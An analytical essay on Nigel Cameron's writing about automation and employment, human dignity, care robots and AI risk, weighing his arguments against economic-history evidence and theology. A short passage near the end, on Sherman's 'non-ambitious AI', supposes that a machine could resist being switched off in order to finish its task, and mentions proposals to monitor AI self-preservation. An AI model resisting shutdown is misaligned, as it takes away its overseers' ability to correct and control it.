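The mathematician Norbert Wiener was gloomier. In 1950 he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. If a machine does a clerk's work for £3 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay the clerk £10. This argument implies low wages, but it implies unemployment only if the clerk cannot live on £3 an hour or the law forbids paying so little. It also depends on the machine being able to do the whole job. A machine that does half the job may make the clerk more productive and worth more to the employer.

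Cameron's most useful source is Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. In a 2013 lecture, Summers recalled learning as a student that only "stupid Luddite people" thought automation would eliminate all jobs. The clever students reasoned that greater output would raise incomes, which would increase demand and so create jobs. Summers came to doubt the last step. A self-driving car replaces the driver rather than helping the driver drive. If machines can also supply whatever people buy with their extra income, demand can grow without creating work for anyone.

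Cameron describes Summers's change of view as "something of a conversion experience". But Summers said only that he was no longer so completely certain, and he did not predict that the jobs would disappear.

### The insurance argument

Cameron's argument requires only that Summers's doubts be reasonable, even if they turn out to be wrong. He argues that governments should prepare for the end of full employment even if it is unlikely, just as sane people insure their houses against fire although the chance of one is tiny. In the 2021 chapter, he added that officials had assumed a pandemic would not happen and had not prepared for one. Economies recover from a pandemic, but he thought the loss of full employment would be permanent.

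In *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (2019), a summary of the book for the British Christian campaign group CARE, he put a number on the risk: "Let's say there's a 25% chance they are right." He was supposing this figure rather than estimating it, and he did not work out how much spending it would justify.

Suppose that the end of full employment would cost an unprepared country £100 billion a year for 20 years, or £2,000 billion in all, and that preparation would save a fifth of this, or £400 billion. If the chance of full employment ending is 25 per cent, the expected saving is £100 billion, which is the most the country should spend on preparation if it cares only about the average result. All these figures are invented except the 25 per cent chance.

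| Chance that full employment ends | Share of the loss that preparation prevents | Most that preparation is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | £100 billion |
| 5% | 20% | £20 billion |
| 25% | 2% | £10 billion |

As Cameron argues, a sceptic who puts the chance at 5 per cent should therefore still spend a good deal on preparation. But whether the preparation works matters just as much, and the comparison with fire insurance is misleading on this point. An insurer can pay for one burnt house because most of its other customers' houses are still standing. Nobody outside a national economy will compensate it for losing its jobs, so preparation has to reduce the harm itself, as a sprinkler does. Cameron argues at length that governments should prepare but says much less about which measures would work.

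His case is stronger than it appears from the table, for two reasons. First, people pay more for insurance than their average loss because a total loss would ruin them, and long unemployment can ruin people too. Second, some measures would be useful even if full employment returned. If retraining and better unemployment benefits saved £40 billion during a temporary disruption, the 75 per cent chance that the disruption is temporary would add £30 billion to their expected value.

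### What happened in the Industrial Revolution

The usual reply to Cameron is that technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. He answers that this leaves out what happened to the workers of the Industrial Revolution. He cites Haldane's figure that the unskilled share of the British workforce rose from about 20 to 40 per cent between 1700 and 1850. Skilled weavers who had worked at home lost their trade to factory machines that children could operate.

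The doubling is well supported, but machines explain only part of it. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, classified the jobs of more than 30,000 men in 26 English parishes and found that the unskilled share rose from 20 to 39 per cent. Industry lost skills, and so did farming, because land passed into fewer hands and small farmers became labourers. The change also began well before the classic years of the Industrial Revolution.

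Cameron takes his figures on pay from *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 per cent. Working hours rose by 20 per cent between 1760 and 1830. Dividing 1.14 by 1.20 gives 0.95, so an hour's work bought about 5 per cent less than before, although this calculation combines two different periods.

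The other numbers are also disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker as 39 per cent. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, had derived the 46 per cent figure partly from Crafts's earlier work. Crafts also lists rival estimates of real wages, including one based on Allen's cost-of-living index, one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and one by Gregory Clark. Whether hourly pay fell at all depends on which estimate is used.

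| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Hourly pay if hours rose 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | 14% | Down 5% |
| Allen's index | 18% | Down 2% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Up 12.5% |
| Clark | 46.5% | Up 22% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, so Cameron's gloomy account of pay may be right. But Crafts also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed, which means employers did not capture most of the gains. Britain's population was growing so fast that, judging by earlier experience, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. On that view, wages grew slowly because technology improved too little to outpace population growth, which is almost the opposite of Cameron's worry about AI.

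Better evidence for Cameron's view appeared after he wrote. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, studied hand spinners of yarn, nearly all of them women. Around 1770 they numbered about 700,000, 8 per cent of the British population. Machines replaced them within a few decades, but in 1851 the new factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. When commissioners surveyed 1,563 parishes for an inquiry into poor relief published in 1834, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider notes that the case is unusual, because few technologies have raised productivity so much in such a large occupation.

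All this supports the claim about disruption far better than the claim about full employment. Haldane found that about half of Britain's population has a job today, much as in the early nineteenth century, and Allen found that real wages rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker. But a woman who lost her spinning work in 1790 might have died before the work came back, so for her a disruption of 50 years was little different from a permanent one.

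### Kodak, Instagram and the cash machine

Cameron's best-known example of value without jobs is from photography. Kodak once employed 145,000 people, whereas Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The technologist Jaron Lanier had used almost the same comparison in his book *Who Owns the Future?*

Cameron's comparison of Kodak with Instagram isn't fair. Kodak's workforce reached 145,000 in 1988, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Disassembling Kodak*, and the company had taken 65 years to reach 100,000. Instagram was less than two years old when Facebook bought it. Kodak also manufactured film, paper and cameras, whereas Instagram wrote software for phones and networks that other companies had built. Cameron counts photo shop staff with Kodak's workers but doesn't count the makers of phones, chips and data centres with Instagram's. Digital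 cameras had also ruined Kodak's film business before Instagram existed.

The example does show how much wealth a few people can now produce. Instagram sold for about $77 million per employee, and most of that money went to the owners. That is a good reason to worry about how an economy shares its income, but it does not show how many jobs photography supports.

The economist Diane Coyle offers a counterexample in which automation increased employment. When banks introduced cash machines in the 1980s, many people expected bank staff to lose their jobs, but the number of employees grew. Staff who no longer spent the day counting out cash could advise customers on savings and handle mortgage applications, and their average pay rose.

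Cameron knew the argument, since his book discusses cash machines and the economists who write about them. To answer it, he would have to argue that the new machines differ from the old ones. A cash machine took over one routine task and left the bank clerk with others. Its effect on jobs is therefore little guide to the effect of a system that can also give savings advice and process mortgages, which is the kind of machine Summers had in mind.

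Coyle agrees with more of Cameron's case than the example suggests. She calls the past policy response to automation "worse than inadequate" and says that many workers in Britain's old industrial towns never found new jobs. She disagrees with him mainly about whether enough work will appear in the long run.

### How many jobs, and whose?

In the summary for CARE, Cameron wrote that "report after report" expected between a third and a half of existing jobs in developed economies to disappear within 15 to 25 years. The reports agreed less than this implies. A quotation at the front of his book gives one estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk and an OECD estimate of 9 per cent. Counting from 2017, the period he named runs from 2032 to 2042, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

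When Cameron's book came out, automation had not yet reduced employment in Britain. Coyle pointed out in 2017 that a larger share of the workforce had jobs than at any time since records began in 1971. Output per hour had barely grown for a decade, whereas heavy investment in robots would have made it grow faster. But she thought even the lower estimate could mean serious disruption. In the 1980s British manufacturing employment fell by nearly 12 per cent and total employment by 4 per cent, and some industrial towns have never recovered.

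Preparation also depends on who loses work. In his book, Cameron predicts a new "rust belt", and his recurring example is the truck driver whose career ends. He also expects office workers to suffer, and cites Richard and Daniel Susskind's prediction that technology will dismantle the traditional professions. But employers can also shrink an occupation by not hiring, which hurts young people who never get a first job. Redundancy pay and retraining for dismissed workers would do little for them, so a government that prepared only for closed factories could adopt the wrong protections.

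### What a job provides besides money

Cameron thinks the deepest problem is what people would do all day. After he lectured at a university in Washington, a student asked whether graduates would have to retire as soon as they left college. He writes that many professional people find their lives "in tatters" after losing a job or retiring early, because they lose their routines, their colleagues and part of their sense of self-worth. Rod Dowler, a former management consultant who is much less worried about robots, similarly writes in LSE Business Review's *Why robots aren't the enemy* (2017) that a job brings self-esteem, independence and a position in the community.

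For this reason Cameron is "no fan" of a universal income, a regular state payment to everyone, employed or not. He says the attention it gets distracts people from the human problem. He therefore disagrees with one of his favourite sources, the conservative writer Charles Murray, whose warning about jobs appeared in an article advocating a guaranteed income.

Cameron's examples suggest that people need an income before they can take up unpaid work, though he is right that a monthly payment does not supply colleagues or a reason to get up. His mother worked in three Edinburgh charity shops after she retired, Bill Gates left Microsoft and set up a foundation, and wealthy socialites sit on the boards of orchestras. All of them already had something to live on. Cameron also treated income as a central problem in the preface to the 2017 book, warning that power would shift to the owners of capital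 and that democracies would need "new models of distribution".

His proposals for governments are mostly about getting started. The book's subtitle is *A Plea for Consensus*, and he wants people to agree that the risk is serious enough to plan for. When he asked a senior official at the US Department of Labor who on her team was working on the question, she said no one and changed the subject. The American trade union federation gave him the same answer. Agreeing that a risk exists is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't settle who should pay and who should receive the money.

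Cameron wants churches to develop a theology of retirement, because Christians have come to think of vocation as a job for life and would need to decide whether God still calls people who do not need to earn. He also wants a theology of leisure, and asks whether the commandment to rest on the Sabbath applies to modern free time. The commandment may offer little guidance to people who do not work, since it prescribes one day of rest alongside six days of labour.

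Cameron's most practical suggestion is volunteering. He describes the church as the world's largest volunteer organisation and says it should prepare to take in many more people. Volunteering gives people routine, company and the knowledge that they are useful, which is most of what Cameron says the unemployed lose. But unpaid workers may replace paid ones. A church that filled a care home with volunteers would help them but could put the care assistants out of work.

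### Can losing a job take away dignity?

On Cameron's account of human dignity, losing work to a robot cannot reduce a person's dignity. If worth does not depend on ability, it does not depend on whether anyone will pay for that ability. A surgeon replaced by a robot, for example, has as much dignity as before.

The surgeon may lose self-worth, the feeling of mattering, and the respect of other people. Losing either is serious, and unemployment can damage both, but neither is dignity in Cameron's sense. Work also provides income and a way of helping others. The case against mass unemployment can rest on these things, so someone who thinks dignity is a useless concept can accept all of it.

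In the preface to his 2017 book, Cameron argues that there is a "non-trivial risk" and that leaders have a duty to prepare for it. The preface never mentions dignity, and the book's index has no entry for it. Cameron was writing for general readers, much as he had used the language of human rights when he spoke to Congress, but here his argument about risk does not need a religious premise.

The 2021 chapter is more religious, and it raises a difficulty for his view of dignity. Cameron writes that God gave human beings "dominion" over creation, to use their minds and hands for him, and that Genesis presents work as good before the fall, when Adam tends the garden. Some theologians think that bearing God's image means exercising dominion. If so, people with no work to do would bear that image less fully, and their worth would depend on function after all. To avoid this, Cameron has to say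 that work is one way people express a worth they already have.

Cameron's idea of dignity has a consequence for policy that he does not draw. If machines did most of the work, many people would be unable to sell their labour, and a society that valued them by their usefulness could decide that it owed them nothing. Anyone who believes that people have equal worth regardless of function must reject that and support some way for them to live decently without a job. This need not be a universal income, but Cameron's idea of dignity gives him a better reason to take one seriously than he acknowledges.

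## Machines that resemble people

CARE commissioned Cameron's *The Robots Are Coming: Us, Them and God* (2017) to help Christians think about robots and artificial intelligence. Cameron opens by predicting that the world will soon be "teeming with new creatures". He writes that they won't be people or animals, but they won't be "things" as people have understood the word either. In *My neighbour, the Robot* (2018), a magazine article that reuses the passage, Cameron calls them "lifeforms" and expects them to become more like us all the time.

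The claim suits some robots better than others. Luckraft (2019) reports in *The Robots are Coming* that Cameron distinguishes six kinds: robots that look like robots, plain machines, toys and pets, algorithms with a voice, algorithms without one, and the "Internet of Things", in which everyday devices exchange data. A smart meter that reports a household's electricity use is a thing in the ordinary sense, but a talking doll that senses a child's mood and starts a conversation about it is harder to classify.

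Christian reviewers liked the book. In his Foundations review, *The Robots are Coming* (2018), the retired pastor Steve Carter called it well researched and thought-provoking, and Luckraft called it a "must read". Both found it repetitive towards the end. Carter also thought it brief on the image of God, which is a more serious fault because Cameron bases human dignity on that belief. The book has 17 short chapters with discussion questions and ends with imagined speeches from 2040 by a prime minister and an archbishop of Canterbury. The format suits a church study group but lets Cameron ask hard questions without answering them.

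### How a robot differs from an implant

Cameron classed both robots and brain implants as faking life, but they raise different problems. In *When Brains and Robots get together, what next?*, Cameron (2020) reviews a book by the bioethicist Calum MacKellar and borrows MacKellar's picture of an office, where a person, the agent, sits at a desk and a machine, the object, sits on it. An implant joins the person and the machine. A robot leaves human nature unchanged, but it is an object that starts to behave like an agent.

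Lewis's argument against redesigning people does not apply directly to robots. A child whose genes somebody chose can object to the choice, but a robot has no grounds to object to its design unless it has some moral status of its own. Evangelical Alliance's *The robots are coming* (2017), a report on a meeting that CARE held about the book, raises a more religious worry, that God made people in his image and people are now making humanoid robots in theirs. But people have always made dolls and statues, so likeness alone cannot be what makes humanoid robots objectionable.

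Cameron settles few of these questions himself. The last column of the table is an inference from his definition of dignity.

| Question | What Cameron wrote | What his idea of dignity implies |
|---|---|---|
| Is a robot a person? | No | No |
| Is it a thing? | Not as people have understood the word | Yes, in that people may own it |
| Could it have human dignity? | He raises "robot rights" as a question | No, whatever it can do |
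| May it look after old people? | He asks whether it can replace human carers | Yes, but not as a reason to withdraw human company |
| May it decide to kill? | He asks whether it should | Probably not |

### Could a robot have dignity?

If dignity is the worth that human beings have because they are human, it does not depend on intelligence. A patient with advanced dementia has it, and a robot would not have it even if it could outthink everyone.

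Cameron's book makes this position harder to hold. According to Carter, it explains the image of God by people's reason, moral choices, creativity, responsibility for the earth and need for relationships. Machines can already reason and produce original work. If these capacities make up the image of God, a sufficiently capable robot would bear some of that image. As with dominion and work, Cameron would have to treat the list as a description of what people typically do and find the source of their worth elsewhere.

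The theologian Robert Song offers such a source in *Robots, AI and human uniqueness*, a chapter in the same 2021 collection as Cameron's essay on jobs. He argues that even if robots gained human levels of intelligence and the other capacities people identify with being human, human beings would keep the calling that God gave them in Genesis and renewed in Christ. They did not earn this calling through their abilities, so a machine could not take it away by matching those abilities. His argument therefore does not rely on the engineering problems that stand in the way of human-like machines.

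This argument is a better foundation for Cameron's view than the list of capacities, but it proves less than Song wants. It shows that human beings would keep their worth, but they would be unique only if God called nobody else in the same way. The argument gives no reason why God could not call a machine. It also depends on Christian or Jewish belief. On Hanna and Kazim's secular account, which bases dignity on mental capacities, a machine's dignity would depend on whether it really had those capacities.

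Song thinks the greater threat to human dignity is the materialism that often underlies AI research. Someone who already regards a human being as a biological machine will easily believe that engineers can build another. But many materialists believe in equal human worth, and a Christian employer can still treat staff as poor substitutes for software. How people treat one another seems a better measure of the danger than what they believe about the mind. The reviewer for Church Times (2021) found the theological part of the collection "a bit speculative" and preferred the practical chapters, including Cameron's.

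None of this settles how people should treat a machine that could suffer. Animals lack human dignity in Cameron's sense, yet cruelty to them is wrong, and the same could be true of robots. Cameron invites the comparison by calling robots lifeforms, and in the 2021 chapter approvingly quotes the entrepreneur Marshall Brain's phrase "second intelligent species". But the closing question that Carter reports is about the owners, and whether having robots will turn them into slave-masters.

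### Carers and companions

CARE's *Robots at Work!*, a blog post based on the book, describes several machines for old people. Panasonic makes a bed that converts into a wheelchair, an experimental robot bear is meant to lift patients, and Hasbro sells robotic cats that keep people company. CARE asks whether we want machines to look after old people just because it saves money, but doesn't answer the question.

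Cameron's idea of dignity applies differently to the bed and the cat. Nobody's worth depends on who does the lifting, which the bed takes over, but the cat takes over company. Suppose a care home gives robotic cats to residents with dementia and then halves the time its staff spend talking to the residents. The residents may not notice and may be just as content. But if their worth does not depend on what they can understand, neither does their claim on other people's attention, and the home is giving them less because they cannot tell the difference. Cameron does not make this argument, but it follows from his premises and is one of the better uses of the concept of dignity.

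The argument is a reason not to cut the staff's time, but it is not a reason to avoid robotic cats. A resident with no visitors may be happier with a robotic cat than with nothing. CARE also mentions evidence that children with autism may respond better to computers than to people, so a rule that human care is always best would harm some of the patients it was meant to protect.

The most important thing about the talking doll is who controls it. Luckraft tells parents to ask who made and programmed such a toy. A company that controls a child's favourite companion can learn and influence what the child fears and wants.

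### "Summoning the demon"

*Are we 'summoning the demon'?* takes its title from Elon Musk, who in 2014 compared developing AI to summoning a demon that one might fail to control. The article is undated, but its references to a May 2019 conference and the Conservative leadership debates suggest that Cameron wrote it in mid-2019. He lists four dangers.

The first is the power of a few huge companies that collect data about everyone. Cameron had often written about this for the British website UnHerd. His articles there include a call in October 2017 to "smash" Silicon Valley's monopolies and a ten-part open letter to the head of Facebook about taxes, news, child safety and censorship in China.

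The second danger is state surveillance. Cameron's example is China's "social credit" system, which he thought showed how far an authoritarian government could go in controlling its citizens. The system was less unified than many Western accounts then implied, and much of it consisted of local trials and blacklists, but his general point does not depend on this example.

The third is weapons that kill without human supervision. In an UnHerd column, Cameron (2017) described a campaign for a treaty against them and suggested that large countries were reluctant because, in Vladimir Putin's words, whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He did not explain what makes such weapons wrong. A defender of dignity could say that a decision to kill needs someone who can recognise the victim's worth and answer for the death. But this objection also applies to landmines, and an autonomous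 weapon might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. Cameron's principle of restraint, that there are things we shall never do whatever the benefit, would support a ban even then, but he never applied it to weapons.

Lewis's claim that power over nature is the power of some people over others fits these three dangers well. It doesn't fit the fourth, superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than human beings). Writing for UnHerd in May 2018, Cameron feared that machines might become "the masters of the human species", in which case no group of people would hold the power.

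Cameron thought that superintelligence might come soon, after many years or never, and that people must take it very seriously because nobody can rule it out. This resembles his insurance argument about jobs, but it is weaker, because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million danger or a one-in-ten danger, and the two would justify very different policies. Even a small chance matters when the possible loss is so large, but that isn't enough to decide whether a government should fund research, restrict companies or stop them.

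### Who signed the 2015 letter?

Cameron cited a 2015 open letter to show that sensible people shared the fear, and named Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Musk, Hawking and Rees in its list of prominent names, but not Gates. Cameron may have confused the letter with a comment by Gates on Reddit. *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*, which quotes a BBC report of January 2015, quotes him as saying that he is "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence".

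The letter was also milder than Cameron suggested. Its signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. Many of them were building the technology, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind. In the 2019 article, Cameron also understated how divided the experts were. He presented Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, as someone with similar concerns, although a year earlier Cameron had told UnHerd's readers that Kelly was much less worried about a disaster.

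### Sherman's "non-ambitious AI"

Cameron recalled in the same article that Brad Sherman, who chaired the 2008 hearing, had asked a House committee that year to fund "non-ambitious AI". Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, defined ambition as a survival instinct and a desire to affect the environment in order to survive, usually with a desire to spread. He observed that his washing machine does not seem to care whether he turns it off, but his pet mouse does. Sherman had urged DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build useful computers without self-awareness, "or at least ambition".

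Sherman may have asked for less than Cameron remembered. According to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in *Brad Sherman*, a satirical Wonkette blog post, Sherman raised the idea during a debate on research bills but proposed no amendment and wanted only discussion and perhaps a report. Cameron also took Sherman's phrase "engineered intelligence" to mean AI, but Sherman used it for genetically engineered brains as well.

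A serious weakness of the idea is that a machine with no survival instinct could still resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. A test for self-awareness might miss such a machine. Timandra Harkness makes a related distinction in UnHerd (2026), writing that AI is starting to show a capacity for agency but not for consciousness.

Sherman tried again in April 2023, when he proposed spending 10 per cent of AI research money on preventing and monitoring self-awareness, volition and ambition (Congressional Record, 2023). In June 2026 he told graduates that he had introduced a bill to fund a "small box" that would watch the "big box" of AI; his office published the speech as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). That month he also asked Congress to state that the government should work with AI companies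 on research to control self-preservation and self-replication (Sherman, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

### Public debate and international talks

Cameron's main proposal is that AI should concern everyone, political leaders above all, and not be left to "ethicists". His example of failure was the UN's AI for Good summit in May 2019, whose government panel consisted of representatives of Tunisia, Zimbabwe and the Bahamas. He said he would believe the international community was serious when that panel brought together "top people" from the governments of the United States, China and the European Union.

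Governments came close to meeting that condition in November 2023, when senior officials from all three attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration they endorsed acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm but set no binding limits. Cameron's condition was about who attends, which is easier to achieve than an agreement.

He appears to have published little on AI since the 2021 chapter, which came out before ChatGPT. Politicians have now taken up the subject he accused them of neglecting. UnHerd reported that in September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament, saying that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10 to 25 per cent. Neither Sobel's bill nor Sherman's is government policy.

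The debate Cameron wanted has produced a disagreement that his proposals do not help to resolve. Sobel wants the government to prohibit superintelligent AI. Harkness thinks attempts to prevent it are futile and would rather strengthen power grids and airports, regulate particular uses and hold people responsible for the harm their systems cause. Both positions are compatible with everything Cameron says about human dignity.

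*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a broad coalition issued in March 2026, is much more specific. "Pro-human" is also Cameron's favourite label, perhaps by coincidence; he said at the 2017 meeting that the Church should become the world's leading "pro-human" organisation. The declaration's supporters want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, its 33 principles also rule out legal personhood for AI, require labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for certain serious harms for which they are responsible. The labels would address the deception that makes imitation troubling, and the rule on personhood answers a question that Cameron left to his readers.

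Cameron does not say which systems a law should cover, who would test them, what result should make a company stop, or what should happen if a country refused to take part. Sherman has at least started on the tests. Another of his draft amendments, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists "indicator properties" of self-awareness, such as whether a system can keep and use a model of itself over time. He still regards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model, but its inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and there is no agreed way to measure ambition in a machine.
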